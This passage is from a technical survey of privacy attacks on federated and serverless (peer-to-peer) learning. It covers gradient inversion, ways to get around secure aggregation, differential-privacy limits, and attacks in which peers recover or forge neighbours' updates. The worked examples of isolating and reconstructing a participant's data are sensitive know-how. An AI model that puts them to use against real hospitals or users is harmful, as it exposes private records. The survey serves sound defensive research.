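| Ghosh and Bhattacharya | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

The two newest attacks do far better than the others after 100 steps and still work after 250. For small images, this casts doubt on the conclusion by Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, that training for several local steps is itself a defence.

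The tests by Xia and colleagues favoured the attacker, though, because each client held only 50 tiny images, the networks were small and untrained, and the attacker knew the labels. The quality of the recovered images fell when clients held more images. Ghosh and Bhattacharya found that it also fell when a client's images came from fewer classes, which is common with non-IID data. The photographs recovered after 100 steps had an LPIPS of 0.12, which is narrowly unrecognisable by the cut-off that Du and colleagues use. The handwriting recovered after 250 steps was closer to the original, with a score of 0.05.

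Sending fewer parameters does not reliably help either. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks image transformers that clients fine-tune with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Clients held 16 CIFAR-10 photographs and took between two and eight local steps. One attack, which searches with an image generator, kept improving as the number of steps increased. Guo and colleagues also recovered small images from this kind of fine-tuning, but failed on large ones.

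### Larger batches, larger images and trained models

Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with $\sqrt{BCHW}$, where $B$ is the number of images, $C$ the number of colour channels, and $H$ and $W$ the height and width. Quadrupling the number of images would double this term. The proof assumes that the attacker's search has a single, well-shaped minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. The limit also cannot show that anyone's data are safe, because the actual error could be lower.

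Du and colleagues argue that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, a different batch can produce exactly the same gradient. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11.7 million parameters, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so it would take 78 such images to exceed the parameter count. In their experiments, attackers had difficulty with far less data than that, and did well only with images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30. Even a recognisable copy could lack the private part. Reconstructed clocks, for example, had the right outline but showed the wrong time.

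How far training has progressed matters at least as much. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found that reconstruction worked only in the early rounds. For one of them, VGG-11, the signal-to-noise ratio stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15. Guo and colleagues explain that a trained model's gradients differ less from one example to another. A phone that joins one random round will probably miss the early rounds, but a hospital that takes part in every round is exposed during them.

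Valadi and colleagues tested five modern image networks on full-size ImageNet photographs. They gave the attacker a batch of one image and its correct label. Only Swin-T leaked coarse shapes and colours, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction to noise. The other four leaked faint colours at most. Three object detectors also resisted attack when clients trained them normally.

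Small design choices changed the outcome. ResNet-18 leaked when normalisation came before each convolution and resisted when it came after, so applying these results to other networks is risky. The researchers also used only one target image per setting and left out image generators and malicious servers. They warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, much like the set-ups that leaked.

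Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The national privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patient information in the model's weights, and the project went no further. The pilot used tabular data, so evidence about photographs would not have settled whether its patients' information was at risk.

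Membership inference may also be less harmful than it sounds. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that a match proves little unless the training data cover the whole population, because the record might belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode. A cancer clinic's records are an exception. So is a client that is one person's phone, because anything an attacker learns about its data is about that person.

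### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the attacks above can use only their sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) introduced the standard protocol. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for each parameter. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

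Suppose clients A, B and C want to add up 5, 2 and 4. A and B share the mask 10, A and C share 3, and B and C share 7.

| Client | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 10 + 3 | 18 |
| B | 2 | − 10 + 7 | −1 |
| C | 4 | − 3 − 7 | −6 |
| Sum | 11 | 0 | 11 |

In practice, the clients do this arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at some large limit. With a limit of 100, they send 18, 99 and 94, which add up to 211, or 11 after wrapping. If each mask is equally likely to be any number below the limit, a masked value on its own reveals nothing about the original value. To avoid sending each other long lists of masks, each pair of clients exchanges public keys through the server, derives a shared secret that the server cannot compute, and expands it into one mask for each model parameter.

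Phones often drop out, which leaves masks that do not cancel. If C disappears before sending anything, the server has 18 − 1 = 17, but the sum for A and B is 7. The extra 10 comes from their masks with C. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into pieces at the start and gives one to each other client. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer pieces reveal nothing. When C drops out, the surviving clients send the server their pieces of C's key, and the server rebuilds the key, works out the masks 3 and 7, and subtracts them.

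This creates a new danger if C was only slow. If its −6 arrives after the server has rebuilt C's masks, the server can compute −6 + 3 + 7 = 4, which is C's private value. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own and splits that into pieces too. The other clients help the server remove the shared masks of a client that dropped out, or the personal mask of a client that stayed, but never both for the same client. An extra round of signed messages stops a dishonest server from giving clients conflicting information about who dropped out.

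### Getting around secure aggregation

The sum of the clients' updates still contains information, and Huang and colleagues note that a server can run gradient inversion on it directly. If every client sends one gradient, the sum is the gradient of a larger batch, and the exact attacks on batches still apply if the combined batch is small enough. For example, ten hospitals with eight images each make a batch of 80.

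Small groups are also vulnerable to collusion between the server and clients. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical round between organisations at 5 to 10 clients. If the server colludes with all but one of them, it can subtract their updates from the total and read the remaining one. A server can get the same result by inventing fake clients, so participants need an independent way to check who the others are.

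Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described another attack in 2022, in which a malicious server isolates one client by sending different models to different clients. The target gets the normal model. The others get a copy in which one layer's biases are so low that none of its neurons activates. Their gradients for that layer are zero, so the sum is the target's gradient alone, even though the cryptography works correctly. Clients can prevent this by deriving their masks partly from a fingerprint of the model they received, so that the masks cancel only if everyone received the same one.

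That check does not help if the server sends everyone the same crafted model, such as Fowl and colleagues' model with brightness bins. In another method, described by Du and colleagues, the server changes the final layer so that only examples of one chosen class produce a useful gradient. If only one example in the whole round belongs to that class, the server can recover its gradient from the sum.

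Guo and colleagues dismiss such attacks as impractical because clients can easily detect the altered models, and Valadi and colleagues cite later work that detects them. But on a phone, the app would have to run the check, and the company that operates the server usually also writes the app. Hospitals are better placed to inspect the models they receive.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result itself, including the sum that secure aggregation reveals. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one person's data. For every set $S$ of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

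$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. To achieve this guarantee, the server clips every update to a maximum size $C$, adds up the clipped updates, and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each parameter. Clipping ensures that one client can shift the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a shift of that size.

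The amount of noise in the average depends heavily on who adds it. With 1,000 clients and $C = \sigma = 1$, if the server adds the noise once to the sum, the average has noise of 1/1,000, or 0.001. If the clients do not trust the server, each can add noise of 1 to its own update. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so the sum has noise of about 32 and the average about 0.032, which is 32 times as much.

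Secure aggregation is a compromise between the two. Each client adds noise of only 0.032, too little to protect its update alone, but the noise in the sum comes to 1, and the server never sees the individual updates. This works only if enough clients stay online and actually add their share of the noise.

Adding noise to the sum of the updates distorts the average more when there are fewer clients. With the same settings, ten hospitals would have noise of 0.1 in the average, 100 times as much as 1,000 phones. A phone usually holds only one person's data, so the system clips the phone's whole update. A hospital holds many patients' data and wants to protect each patient, so it has to limit each one's effect on the gradient and add noise during its own training.

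### What the guarantee says about reconstruction

The definition leads directly to a limit on reconstruction. Suppose an attacker who had never seen a result based on your data would guess your secret with probability $p$. Apply the definition to the event that the guess is right, and the attacker's chance after seeing the result is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta$$

For a random four-digit code, $p$ is 0.0001. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the chance rises to at most 0.03%, ignoring $\delta$. The limit is 1.5% with $\varepsilon = 5$ and 30% with $\varepsilon = 8$. With $\varepsilon = 10$ it exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the attacker. The limit holds for any attacker, whatever its method or computing power.

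Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, give a limit in terms of distance. If a model has $m$ parameters, then with probability at least $1 - 2q$, any input that exactly reproduces the noisy gradient differs from the real one by at least

$$\frac{C\sigma\left(\sqrt{m} - a\sqrt{\log(1/q)}\right)}{\ell}$$

where $a$ is a constant and $\ell$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the input changes. This is weaker than it looks. The proof assumes that every possible gradient comes from some input, which cannot be true when the model has more parameters than the input has values. And a sensible attacker would not try to reproduce the noise exactly. It would look for a plausible image that roughly fits.

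Noise can also stop a particular attack at levels far too low to provide a useful privacy guarantee. In tests on handwritten characters, Xia and colleagues clipped each example's gradient and added noise at every local step. Their attack reached 23.5 decibels with $\sigma$ at 0.005, 19.0 at 0.05 and 15.6 at 0.5. They did not measure how much the noise hurt the model's accuracy. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier researchers who relied on noise alone lost more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though starting from a pre-trained model and using very large batches reduce this drop.

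### What deployed systems do

Google's phone keyboard is the best-documented case. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty of its models, two of which also used secure aggregation. They state the privacy loss on a different scale, $\rho$, and their values lie between 0.2 and 2. The usual conversion is

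$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta$ at one in ten billion, that gives $\varepsilon$ between about 4.5 and 15.6. At the lower end, an attacker's chance of guessing the four-digit code is at most 0.9%. At the upper end, the simple limit above is too loose to rule out any chance of success, but this doesn't show that an attack would work.

Google has developed confidential federated computation so that users don't have to trust its server to add the noise. The phone encrypts its update so that only a particular program can read it. That program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it is running. The program adds up the updates, adds the noise and releases only the result. If the code is public, outsiders can check that it does what Google promises. Daly and colleagues recommend this approach because it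 makes the server's privacy guarantee verifiable. Users still have to trust the chip's maker, and their updates could be exposed if someone finds a way to read data inside the environment.

### Lighter defences, and attackers who know about them

Because noise lowers accuracy, many researchers have looked for defences that lower it less. One is gradient pruning, in which the client sets the smallest entries of its gradient to zero. Another is quantization, in which the client rounds each entry to one of a few values. Du and colleagues found that rounding to two bits per entry stopped the attacks they tried on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy by no more than five percentage points. Clipping without noise had almost no effect on the attacks. They conclude that even trivial processing is an easy defence.

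An attacker can adapt to a client's defenses. In *Learning to Invert* (2022), the attacker takes data similar to the client's, computes gradients on it, and trains a network to turn gradients back into data. If the attacker knows that the client prunes or rounds its gradients, it can do the same to the gradients it trains the network on.

*Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) measures how much less a defence protects when the attacker knows about it. The attacker tries to infer a property of a batch of census records, and its advantage runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect inference. Pruning cut an unprepared attacker's advantage to zero, but an attacker who knew about the pruning reached 0.78, compared with 0.94 when there was no defence. Sending only the sign of each entry, which is coarser than two-bit rounding, also failed against an informed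 attacker. A third defence, which altered the gradients to mislead the attacker, raised the informed attacker's advantage to 1. Only clipping with differentially private noise brought the informed attacker's advantage close to zero.

Inferring a property is easier than reconstructing a photograph, so these results do not directly contradict those of Du and colleagues. But reconstruction shows a similar pattern. *SVDefense* (2025) tests five defences on handwritten digits, three of them forms of pruning, and finds that they protect much less once the attacker adapts. The attack by Xia and colleagues worked on handwriting without adapting, still reaching 23.0 decibels, down from 24.2, when clients pruned 90% of the entries at every local step.

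The defences proposed in 2026 try to disturb the update more carefully. Ren and Zhang add noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that the update keeps a fixed angle to the true direction and training still makes progress. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the noise is (−8, 6), the client sends (−5, 10), whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.45. Ren and Zhang report that, against five existing attacks, their method balances privacy and accuracy better than earlier defences.

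However, an attacker who knows the angle can use it to test whether the client trained on a particular record. The attacker computes that record's gradient and measures the angle between it and what the client sent. A wrong guess such as (4, 3) gives 0.18 instead of 0.45. With millions of parameters, a wrong record would hardly ever match by chance. The test works only if the client trained on one record or the attacker knows the rest of the batch, and differential privacy would prevent it even then.

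Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, disturb only the fine detail in the 10% of convolutional channels that matter most to the model's predictions. They report unrecognisable reconstructions and almost no loss of accuracy. The rest of the update stays exact, which may be enough for an informed attacker to reconstruct the data. Du and colleagues got a better reconstruction by matching the gradient of a single GoogLeNet block, which holds 2.3% of the network's parameters, than by matching the full gradient.

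In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) have each client keep its final classification layer and a short list of numbers private. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns that list into the weights of the client's main network, and the client sends only the hypernetwork's parameters. The server then lacks the layer and the list, both of which it needs to compute a dummy gradient. The researchers report accuracy similar to FedAvg's. The method adds no noise, so it gives no differential privacy. An attacker could also try to search for the layer and the list together with the images, much as Xia and colleagues search for the missing steps.

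## What can a peer learn about other peers' data?

Pasquini and colleagues trace the leakage between neighbouring peers to two causes. First, until the peers reach consensus, each peer's model reflects its own data and its neighbours' data more than the data of other peers. Second, a peer with several neighbours receives several models at once, so it can combine them to isolate what one neighbour contributed.

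### Leakage before consensus

Suppose five peers form a chain and each averages its own model with those of its neighbours, so the peers at the ends average two models and the others average three. The second peer's update enters the first peer's model with a weight of 1/2. The fifth peer's update passes through the three peers in between and first arrives with a weight of only 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/54. With a server and five equally weighted clients, every update would have a weight of 1/5. When Pasquini and colleagues trained models on such a chain, the first peer's model had a higher loss on a peer's data the further away that peer was.

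They then measured how much this helps with membership inference. Their attack computes a score from the model's predicted probabilities. The score is low when the model is confident and correct, so the attack treats examples with low scores as training data. A malicious peer ran it on the models its neighbours sent. For comparison, a malicious client in a system with a server ran it on the shared model. The topologies included a torus of 36 peers and a real social network of 32 people with about six connections each. The peers trained a small image classifier on equal random shares of one of three photograph collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL10. The researchers repeated each combination 16 times with a randomly chosen attacker.

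Systems with and without a server learn at different speeds, so the researchers compared them at equal levels of overfitting, measured as the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. The neighbours' models leaked more than the shared model until the peers reached consensus, when the two leaked equally. Even when the gap was close to zero, the peer's attack still worked, while the client could do little better than guess.

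Leakage was higher on sparser graphs, falling as the number of neighbours per peer rose from 3 to 24 on random graphs of 36 peers. It was also higher on a torus of 64 peers than on one of 36. Taking two or three local steps per round instead of one increased leakage too. A test with film reviews gave similar results, so the effect is not limited to images.

Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, studied the same kind of attack on up to 150 peers that exchanged models at irregular times. They found that leakage depends on how quickly the models mix. In the sparsest graphs, where each peer had two neighbours, the attack identified up to 91.8% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others if the neighbours stayed the same. That figure was at most 20.3% on any of the four datasets if the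 peers kept changing places in the graph.

On a dataset of shopping records, uneven (non-IID) data reduced the model's accuracy from 77.4% to 52.4% and increased leakage throughout training. Changing neighbours made up only part of the difference.

Touat and colleagues also found that a model that overfits early keeps leaking after it starts to generalise better. Two models with the same gap in accuracy can therefore leak different amounts, so the comparison at equal overfitting is less reliable than it looks. Both studies give the attacker the best possible threshold for separating training data from other data, which a real attacker would need the victim's data to find. The measured success is therefore an upper limit for this attack, although a more sophisticated attack might do better.

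### Subtracting the other neighbours

A neighbour's model mixes what it learned from its own data with what it received from others. The attacker can estimate the second part from its other neighbours' models and subtract it, a method that Pasquini and colleagues call functional marginalization. If the attacker holds $m$ models, including its own, it computes

$$\mathring{\theta}_v = m\,\theta_v - \sum_{u \neq v} \theta_u$$

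where $\theta_v$ is the victim's model and the sum covers the other $m - 1$.

On a torus, the attacker holds five models. If one parameter is 5.2 in the victim's model and 5.0 in the other four, the attacker computes 5 × 5.2 − 4 × 5.0 = 6.0, which magnifies the victim's difference from the others from 0.2 to 1.0. A malicious client uses the same arithmetic in model replacement to magnify its own update.

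The method works only if the attacker's other neighbours are a fair substitute for the rest of the network. Early in training, the peers' models are far apart and the estimate is poor, so attacking the received model directly works better. Subtraction works better once the models are closer together, though it makes no difference at exact consensus. The attacker can estimate the consensus distance from the models it receives and use it to choose between the two attacks.

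### Recovering a neighbour's gradient

To reconstruct training examples, the attacker needs the victim's gradient $g$ and the model at which the victim computed it. The victim starts the round with a model $\theta_v^t$, takes a step of size $\eta$, and sends

$$\theta_v^{t+1/2} = \theta_v^t - \eta\, g \qquad \text{so that} \qquad g = \frac{\theta_v^t - \theta_v^{t+1/2}}{\eta}$$

Unlike a server, a peer does not normally know $\theta_v^t$, because the victim computed it by averaging the updates of its own neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues identify three situations in which a peer can find it anyway:

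- In the first round, all peers start from the same parameters, so the attacker's own model is also the victim's.
- At consensus, all peers again hold the same model.
- If the attacker is linked to all the victim's neighbours, it has received every update that went into the victim's average and can compute the average itself.

For example, suppose the victim has two neighbours, the attacker and one other peer, and these two are also linked. In the last round, the victim sent 6 for some parameter, the attacker sent 3 and the other peer sent 9. The attacker has all three values, so it knows that the victim's average was 6. If the victim now sends 5.8 and the step size is 0.1, the victim's gradient was (6 − 5.8) / 0.1 = 2.

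The attacker needs to know the starting model almost exactly, because dividing by a small step size turns a modest error in the model into a large one in the gradient. If the attacker had no link to the other peer and guessed 7 instead of 9, it would compute an average of 5.33 and a gradient of −4.7.

When peers' models agree, an attacker can estimate a peer's gradient by subtracting the peer's updated model from the attacker's own and dividing by the step size. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this opportunity is unavoidable because the protocol aims for consensus. But consensus is less useful to the attacker while peers train on different data, because their local steps keep pushing their models slightly apart. These differences are roughly proportional to the step size, so after the division, the error in the estimate is comparable to the differences between the peers' gradients. Consensus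 also tends to come late in training, when gradients are harder to invert. The attacker has a better opportunity in the first round, when peers start from the same parameters and the attacker gets the exact gradient of an untrained network. Peers could prevent this by starting from different parameters, but averaging such models can work badly.

Whether an attacker is linked to all the victim's neighbours depends on the topology. On a ring of four or more peers, or on the 36-peer torus, no two neighbours of a peer are linked to each other, so an attacker with only its assigned links never meets the condition. An attacker in a social network may well meet it, because a person's friends often know each other. Many protocols also let peers choose their neighbours, so an attacker can connect to more of the victim's neighbours.

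The attacker does not need to know in advance who the victim's neighbours are, as long as it is connected to all of them too. It can average different combinations of last round's updates and look for the average closest to the model the victim sends now. One gradient step changes a model only slightly, so the correct combination should be the closest. A wrong combination is very unlikely to fit by chance when the model has millions of parameters. The attacker needs to stay connected to the victim for only two consecutive rounds, so the method also works when neighbours change.

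Once the attacker has the gradient, it can apply the same inversion methods as a server. Pasquini and colleagues used these methods to reconstruct CIFAR-10 photographs from a batch of 16, with the same quality a server would get under the same conditions.

### Forging an update that sets the victim's model

An active attacker linked to all the victim's neighbours can do more than observe. Pasquini and colleagues describe a state-override attack, in which one forged update cancels all the others in the victim's average and replaces them with a model of the attacker's choice. If the victim averages $m$ models and the attacker wants the result to be $\tilde{\theta}$, it sends

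$$\theta_A = m\,\tilde{\theta} - \sum_{u \neq A} \theta_u$$

where the sum covers the victim's own update and those of its other neighbours.

In the example above, suppose the victim sends 5.8, the other peer sends 8.8, and the attacker wants the victim's parameter to be 2. The attacker sends 3 × 2 − 5.8 − 8.8 = −8.6, and the victim computes (5.8 + 8.8 − 8.6) / 3 = 2. The attacker can remove the honest updates exactly because it sees them, whereas a malicious client attempting model replacement cannot see them and has to rely on them roughly cancelling out.

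The attack requires the victim to take a plain average and accept updates of any size. The attacker must also send its update after receiving all the others. If a fixed schedule prevents that, the attacker can use the previous round's updates instead. In a test of this workaround on the three-peer example, the attacker still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model, and almost all of it by the end of training.

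The attacker can now do what a cheating server does. In one round it gives the victim a model with specially crafted parameters, and in the next it receives the victim's update, computes the exact gradient and inverts it. The researchers reconstructed photographs from a batch of 64 using parameters that Boenisch and colleagues designed to separate the examples in a batch. The attacker can target several victims at once by sending each neighbour a different update. It could also use the forged update to give the victim a backdoored model.

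An echo attack requires fewer links. The attacker isolates the victim's contribution by subtracting the other neighbours' models, then sends the result to all its neighbours, including the victim. This makes the victim's model increasingly overfit its own data. The attacker needs no training data and does not have to train a model. On the 36-peer torus, the gap between the victim's training and test accuracy grew to about ten times that of other peers according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives a fourfold increase. Even after the peers reached consensus, membership inference was still more successful than without the attack. Victims with more neighbours were less affected because the echoed model had less weight in their average.

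### Reaching peers that are not neighbours

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) shows that a passive attacker can often separate out the updates of distant peers, even though other peers blend those updates several times before the attacker sees them.

In gossip averaging without training, each peer starts with one private value, and the peers repeatedly average their values. Every message an attacking peer receives is a weighted sum of the private values. If the attacker knows the topology and the weights, each message gives it a linear equation in those values.

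Suppose peers A, B, C and D form a line, and A is the attacker. Each peer gives a weight of 1/3 to each neighbour and the rest to itself. The private values are $a = 0$, $b = 3$, $c = 9$ and $d = 18$. A knows its own value and receives messages only from B.

| Round | B sends | What the message contains | What the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | $b$ | $b = 3$ |
| 2 | 4 | $(a + b + c)/3$ | $c = 12 - 0 - 3 = 9$ |
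| 3 | 5 | $(3a + 3b + 2c + d)/9$ | $d = 45 - 0 - 9 - 18 = 18$ |

After three messages, the attacker has everyone's value, including that of D, who is three links away. Written as a matrix equation, its knowledge is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \frac13 & \frac13 & \frac13 & 0 \\ \frac13 & \frac13 & \frac29 & \frac19 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ c \\ d \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \\ 4 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

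In a larger network, the attacker simplifies this matrix by row reduction, adding and subtracting multiples of rows until each is as simple as possible. If a row ends up with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the attacker can calculate the corresponding peer's value. A row with several non-zero entries gives only a relation between those peers' values. For example, if a fifth peer, E, were connected only to C, with the same weights as D, every message would contain $d$ and $e$ in equal amounts, so the attacker would learn their sum but neither value.

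The matrix depends on the topology and the weights but not on the private values. An attacker, or a designer checking a network, can therefore work out before the protocol starts which peers will be exposed. There seems to be no simple rule for predicting exposure from the shape of the graph. El Mrini and colleagues give small examples in which adding one peer exposes everyone, and others in which it protects most of the network.

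Attackers with more neighbours can usually expose more peers. In gossip averaging on random graphs of 50 peers, the rank correlation between an attacker's number of neighbours and the number of peers it exposed was 0.94, where 1 would mean that attackers with more neighbours always exposed more peers. The correlation was also 0.94 on a network of Facebook friends, where attackers mostly exposed members of their own community. Neither correlation was measured in actual training.

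### From private values to changing gradients

In training, each peer's gradient changes from round to round, which adds new unknowns as fast as the attacker receives new equations. El Mrini and colleagues get around this by assuming that each peer's gradient is a constant plus a little random variation. The attacker first subtracts its own contributions from the messages. What remains in round $t$ (counting from 0) is approximately

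$$y_t \approx \left(\sum_{i=0}^{t} W_H^{\,i}\right) g$$

where $g$ contains the honest peers' gradients and $W_H$ is the part of the mixing matrix that describes the averaging among them. The sum appears because every peer adds its gradient again in each round, and earlier contributions have been through more rounds of mixing. The attacker sees only the rows of $y_t$ that belong to its neighbours. It collects these over many rounds and finds the gradients that fit them best by least squares, which minimises the total squared error. It then inverts each gradient separately.

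The hardest test was a line of 31 peers with the attacker at one end. With a one-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, which allows exact inversion, the reconstructed photographs were informative for peers up to 28 hops away. With a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, where the attacker had to search for matching images, reconstructions were accurate up to 26 hops away. The attack ran for about as many rounds as a message takes to cross the graph.

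The researchers also used a 15-peer network whose connections represent marriages between families in fifteenth-century Florence. Most peers, except those at the edge of the network, could reconstruct a large share of the others' images. An image counted as reconstructed if its signal-to-noise ratio was above 10 decibels, which is a low bar.

These results rest on demanding assumptions. Each peer held only one training example. With more, the attacker would recover an averaged gradient and face the usual difficulties of inverting a batch. The attack began when the model had nearly converged and its gradients were changing slowly. The step sizes were also tiny, at 0.00001 for the Florentine graph and 0.000001 for the digits on the line, whereas Pasquini and colleagues started training at 0.1. The models differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but El Mrini and colleagues found that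 accurate reconstruction became impossible when the step size was too large. The experiments show that distance alone does not protect a peer, but leave open whether an attacker could reach across 28 peers in an ordinary training run.

### Does the attacker know the topology?

The attack on distant peers also requires the attacker to know the whole topology and all the weights. El Mrini and colleagues argue that this assumption is often realistic. Collaborations between hospitals are usually public, for example, and attackers inside the network know at least their own connections.

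An attacker might also infer the topology from the models, because peers that average their models together end up with more similar parameters than peers that don't. *From Models to Network Topologies* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used this similarity to predict which peers were linked in networks of 10 to 87 peers. One measure was how often the method ranked a real link above a pair of unlinked peers; guessing would do this 50% of the time. An attacker with all the models, but no data or known links, ranked them correctly 76% to 81% of the time across six datasets. An attacker who also had everyone's data and already knew some of the links did so 83% to 87% of the time.

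The paper's other measure, F1, combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links found, and it makes the attack look more accurate than it is. When the attacker knew some of the links, the best method scored about 0.85 to 0.89, but a simple classifier that could not tell linked from unlinked peers still scored about 0.80.

This does little to help an attacker reconstruct distant peers' data. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker has every peer's model, while an ordinary peer receives only its neighbours' models. An attacker with every model would not need to work through chains of neighbours. The system of equations also requires the actual weights, so a partly wrong graph could ruin the reconstruction.

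### When peers see only sums

Peers can use secure aggregation so that each one learns only a sum of its neighbours' updates. Colluding peers may still separate the updates by combining their sums. Suppose three of them learn that the updates $A$, $B$ and $C$ satisfy $A + B = 7$, $B + C = 9$ and $A + C = 8$. Adding these equations and halving the result gives $A + B + C = 12$, so $A$ is 3, $B$ is 4 and $C$ is 5.

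Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2025), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, tested how often colluding peers can recover private values when they follow the protocol and do not choose their positions in the network. Three colluding peers with 15 neighbours between them recovered at least one private value in 11.0% of cases, after an average of 8.8 sums each. The size of the rest of the network made no difference.

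In the example, the three colluding peers form a loop of six links with A, B and C. Dekker and colleagues prove that colluding peers need such a loop to recover a value exactly, so exact recovery is impossible in a graph without loops. If the shortest loop in the graph has length $2k$, at least $k$ peers must collude.

El Mrini and colleagues reconstructed data from peers connected in a line, even though a line has no loops. The proof assumes that private values change over time, that the attackers have no other information, and that no colluding peer has just one honest neighbour. The attack on distant peers instead treats gradients as nearly constant and combines information from many rounds. They say that, with a small change to the equations, it still works when the attacker sees only sums. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attacker recovering an approximate copy of the data.

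In these attacks, the colluding peers know how much weight each update has in a sum. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also covers cases where the weights are secret. If a colluding peer has only one honest neighbour, the group can subtract its own contributions and read that neighbour's update directly. In harder cases, the attackers rescale the numbers so that all the weights become small whole numbers. The same few weights apply to every model parameter, so the attackers have a lot of evidence about them. They then use lattice reduction, a code-breaking method for finding short vectors of whole numbers, to search for weights that fit.

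In 100 random graphs with ten peers and 20 links, six colluding peers found a set of candidate weights that included all the correct ones 98% of the time. The set averaged about 1,500 candidates, and the attackers could not always tell which were correct. Some wrong candidates still produced recognisable photographs. With eight colluding peers, there were only about 18 candidates.

Even with the right weights, the attackers can recover an honest peer's exact gradient only in the first round, because in later rounds they recover the model the peer sent but not the one it started from. The attack also needs at least as many colluding peers as honest ones in the part of the graph under attack, so it is a threat mainly where one attacker can create many false identities. It fails on a complete graph with equal weights because every colluding peer receives the same sum.

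## Is training without a server more private or less?

Training without a server removes the one participant that receives everyone's updates, but it also lets every peer receive some updates directly. Researchers disagree about which change matters more, mainly because they compare peers against different kinds of server and study different ways of training.

### The case that peers gain nothing

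Pasquini and colleagues compare a curious peer with a curious client and a curious server in a server-based system. The peer always has the advantage over the client, which sees only the shared model. Matching the server is harder, but a peer that connects to every other peer can recover each one's exact gradient, as a server can. A server-based system has at most one participant this powerful, while a network of peers may have many.

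They also argue that no topology removes the privacy risk, because sparse graphs make membership inference easier and extra links make it easier for an attacker to isolate one neighbour's gradient.

An organiser could assign the links between peers to keep attackers from surrounding their victims. But a dishonest organiser could link itself to everyone, so the peers would again depend on a central party. Peers could instead accept links only from participants they trust. That seems feasible for a few hospitals that know one another, but much less feasible for phones owned by strangers.

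### Averaging the leakage over the whole network

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They calculate how much an attacker at a random position learns about the other participants on average. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Treating the participants' gradients as independent Gaussian variables, they derive the order

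$$I_{\text{server}} \ \ge\ I_{\text{peers}} \ >\ I_{\text{peers, SA}} \ \ge\ I_{\text{server, SA}}$$

where SA stands for secure aggregation. A curious server without secure aggregation learns the most, and an attacker that sees only the average of all the clients' gradients learns the least. Peers fall in between, and they match the server-based systems only on a complete graph.

Without secure aggregation, a server sees every gradient, while a peer sees only its neighbours'. The average leakage to a peer is therefore the leakage to a server multiplied by the share of possible links that exist. On the 36-peer torus, each peer has four neighbours among 35 others, which gives 11% of the server's leakage. The risk is uneven, because an attacking peer sees the whole gradient of each of its four neighbours and nothing from the other 31 peers.

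With secure aggregation, attacker $k$ receives only a weighted sum of its neighbours' gradients and its own. If $a_{kj}$ is the weight of peer $j$ in that sum, the attacker learns

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{S_k}{S_k - a_{ki}^2} \qquad \text{with} \qquad S_k = \sum_{j \neq k} a_{kj}^2$$

bits about each parameter of peer $i$'s gradient. (The printed proof leaves a constant inside the logarithm that should cancel, but the order is the same without it.) For $d$ neighbours with equal weights, the formula becomes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{d}{d-1}$. An attacker with a single neighbour learns that neighbour's gradient completely, because nothing else is in the sum.

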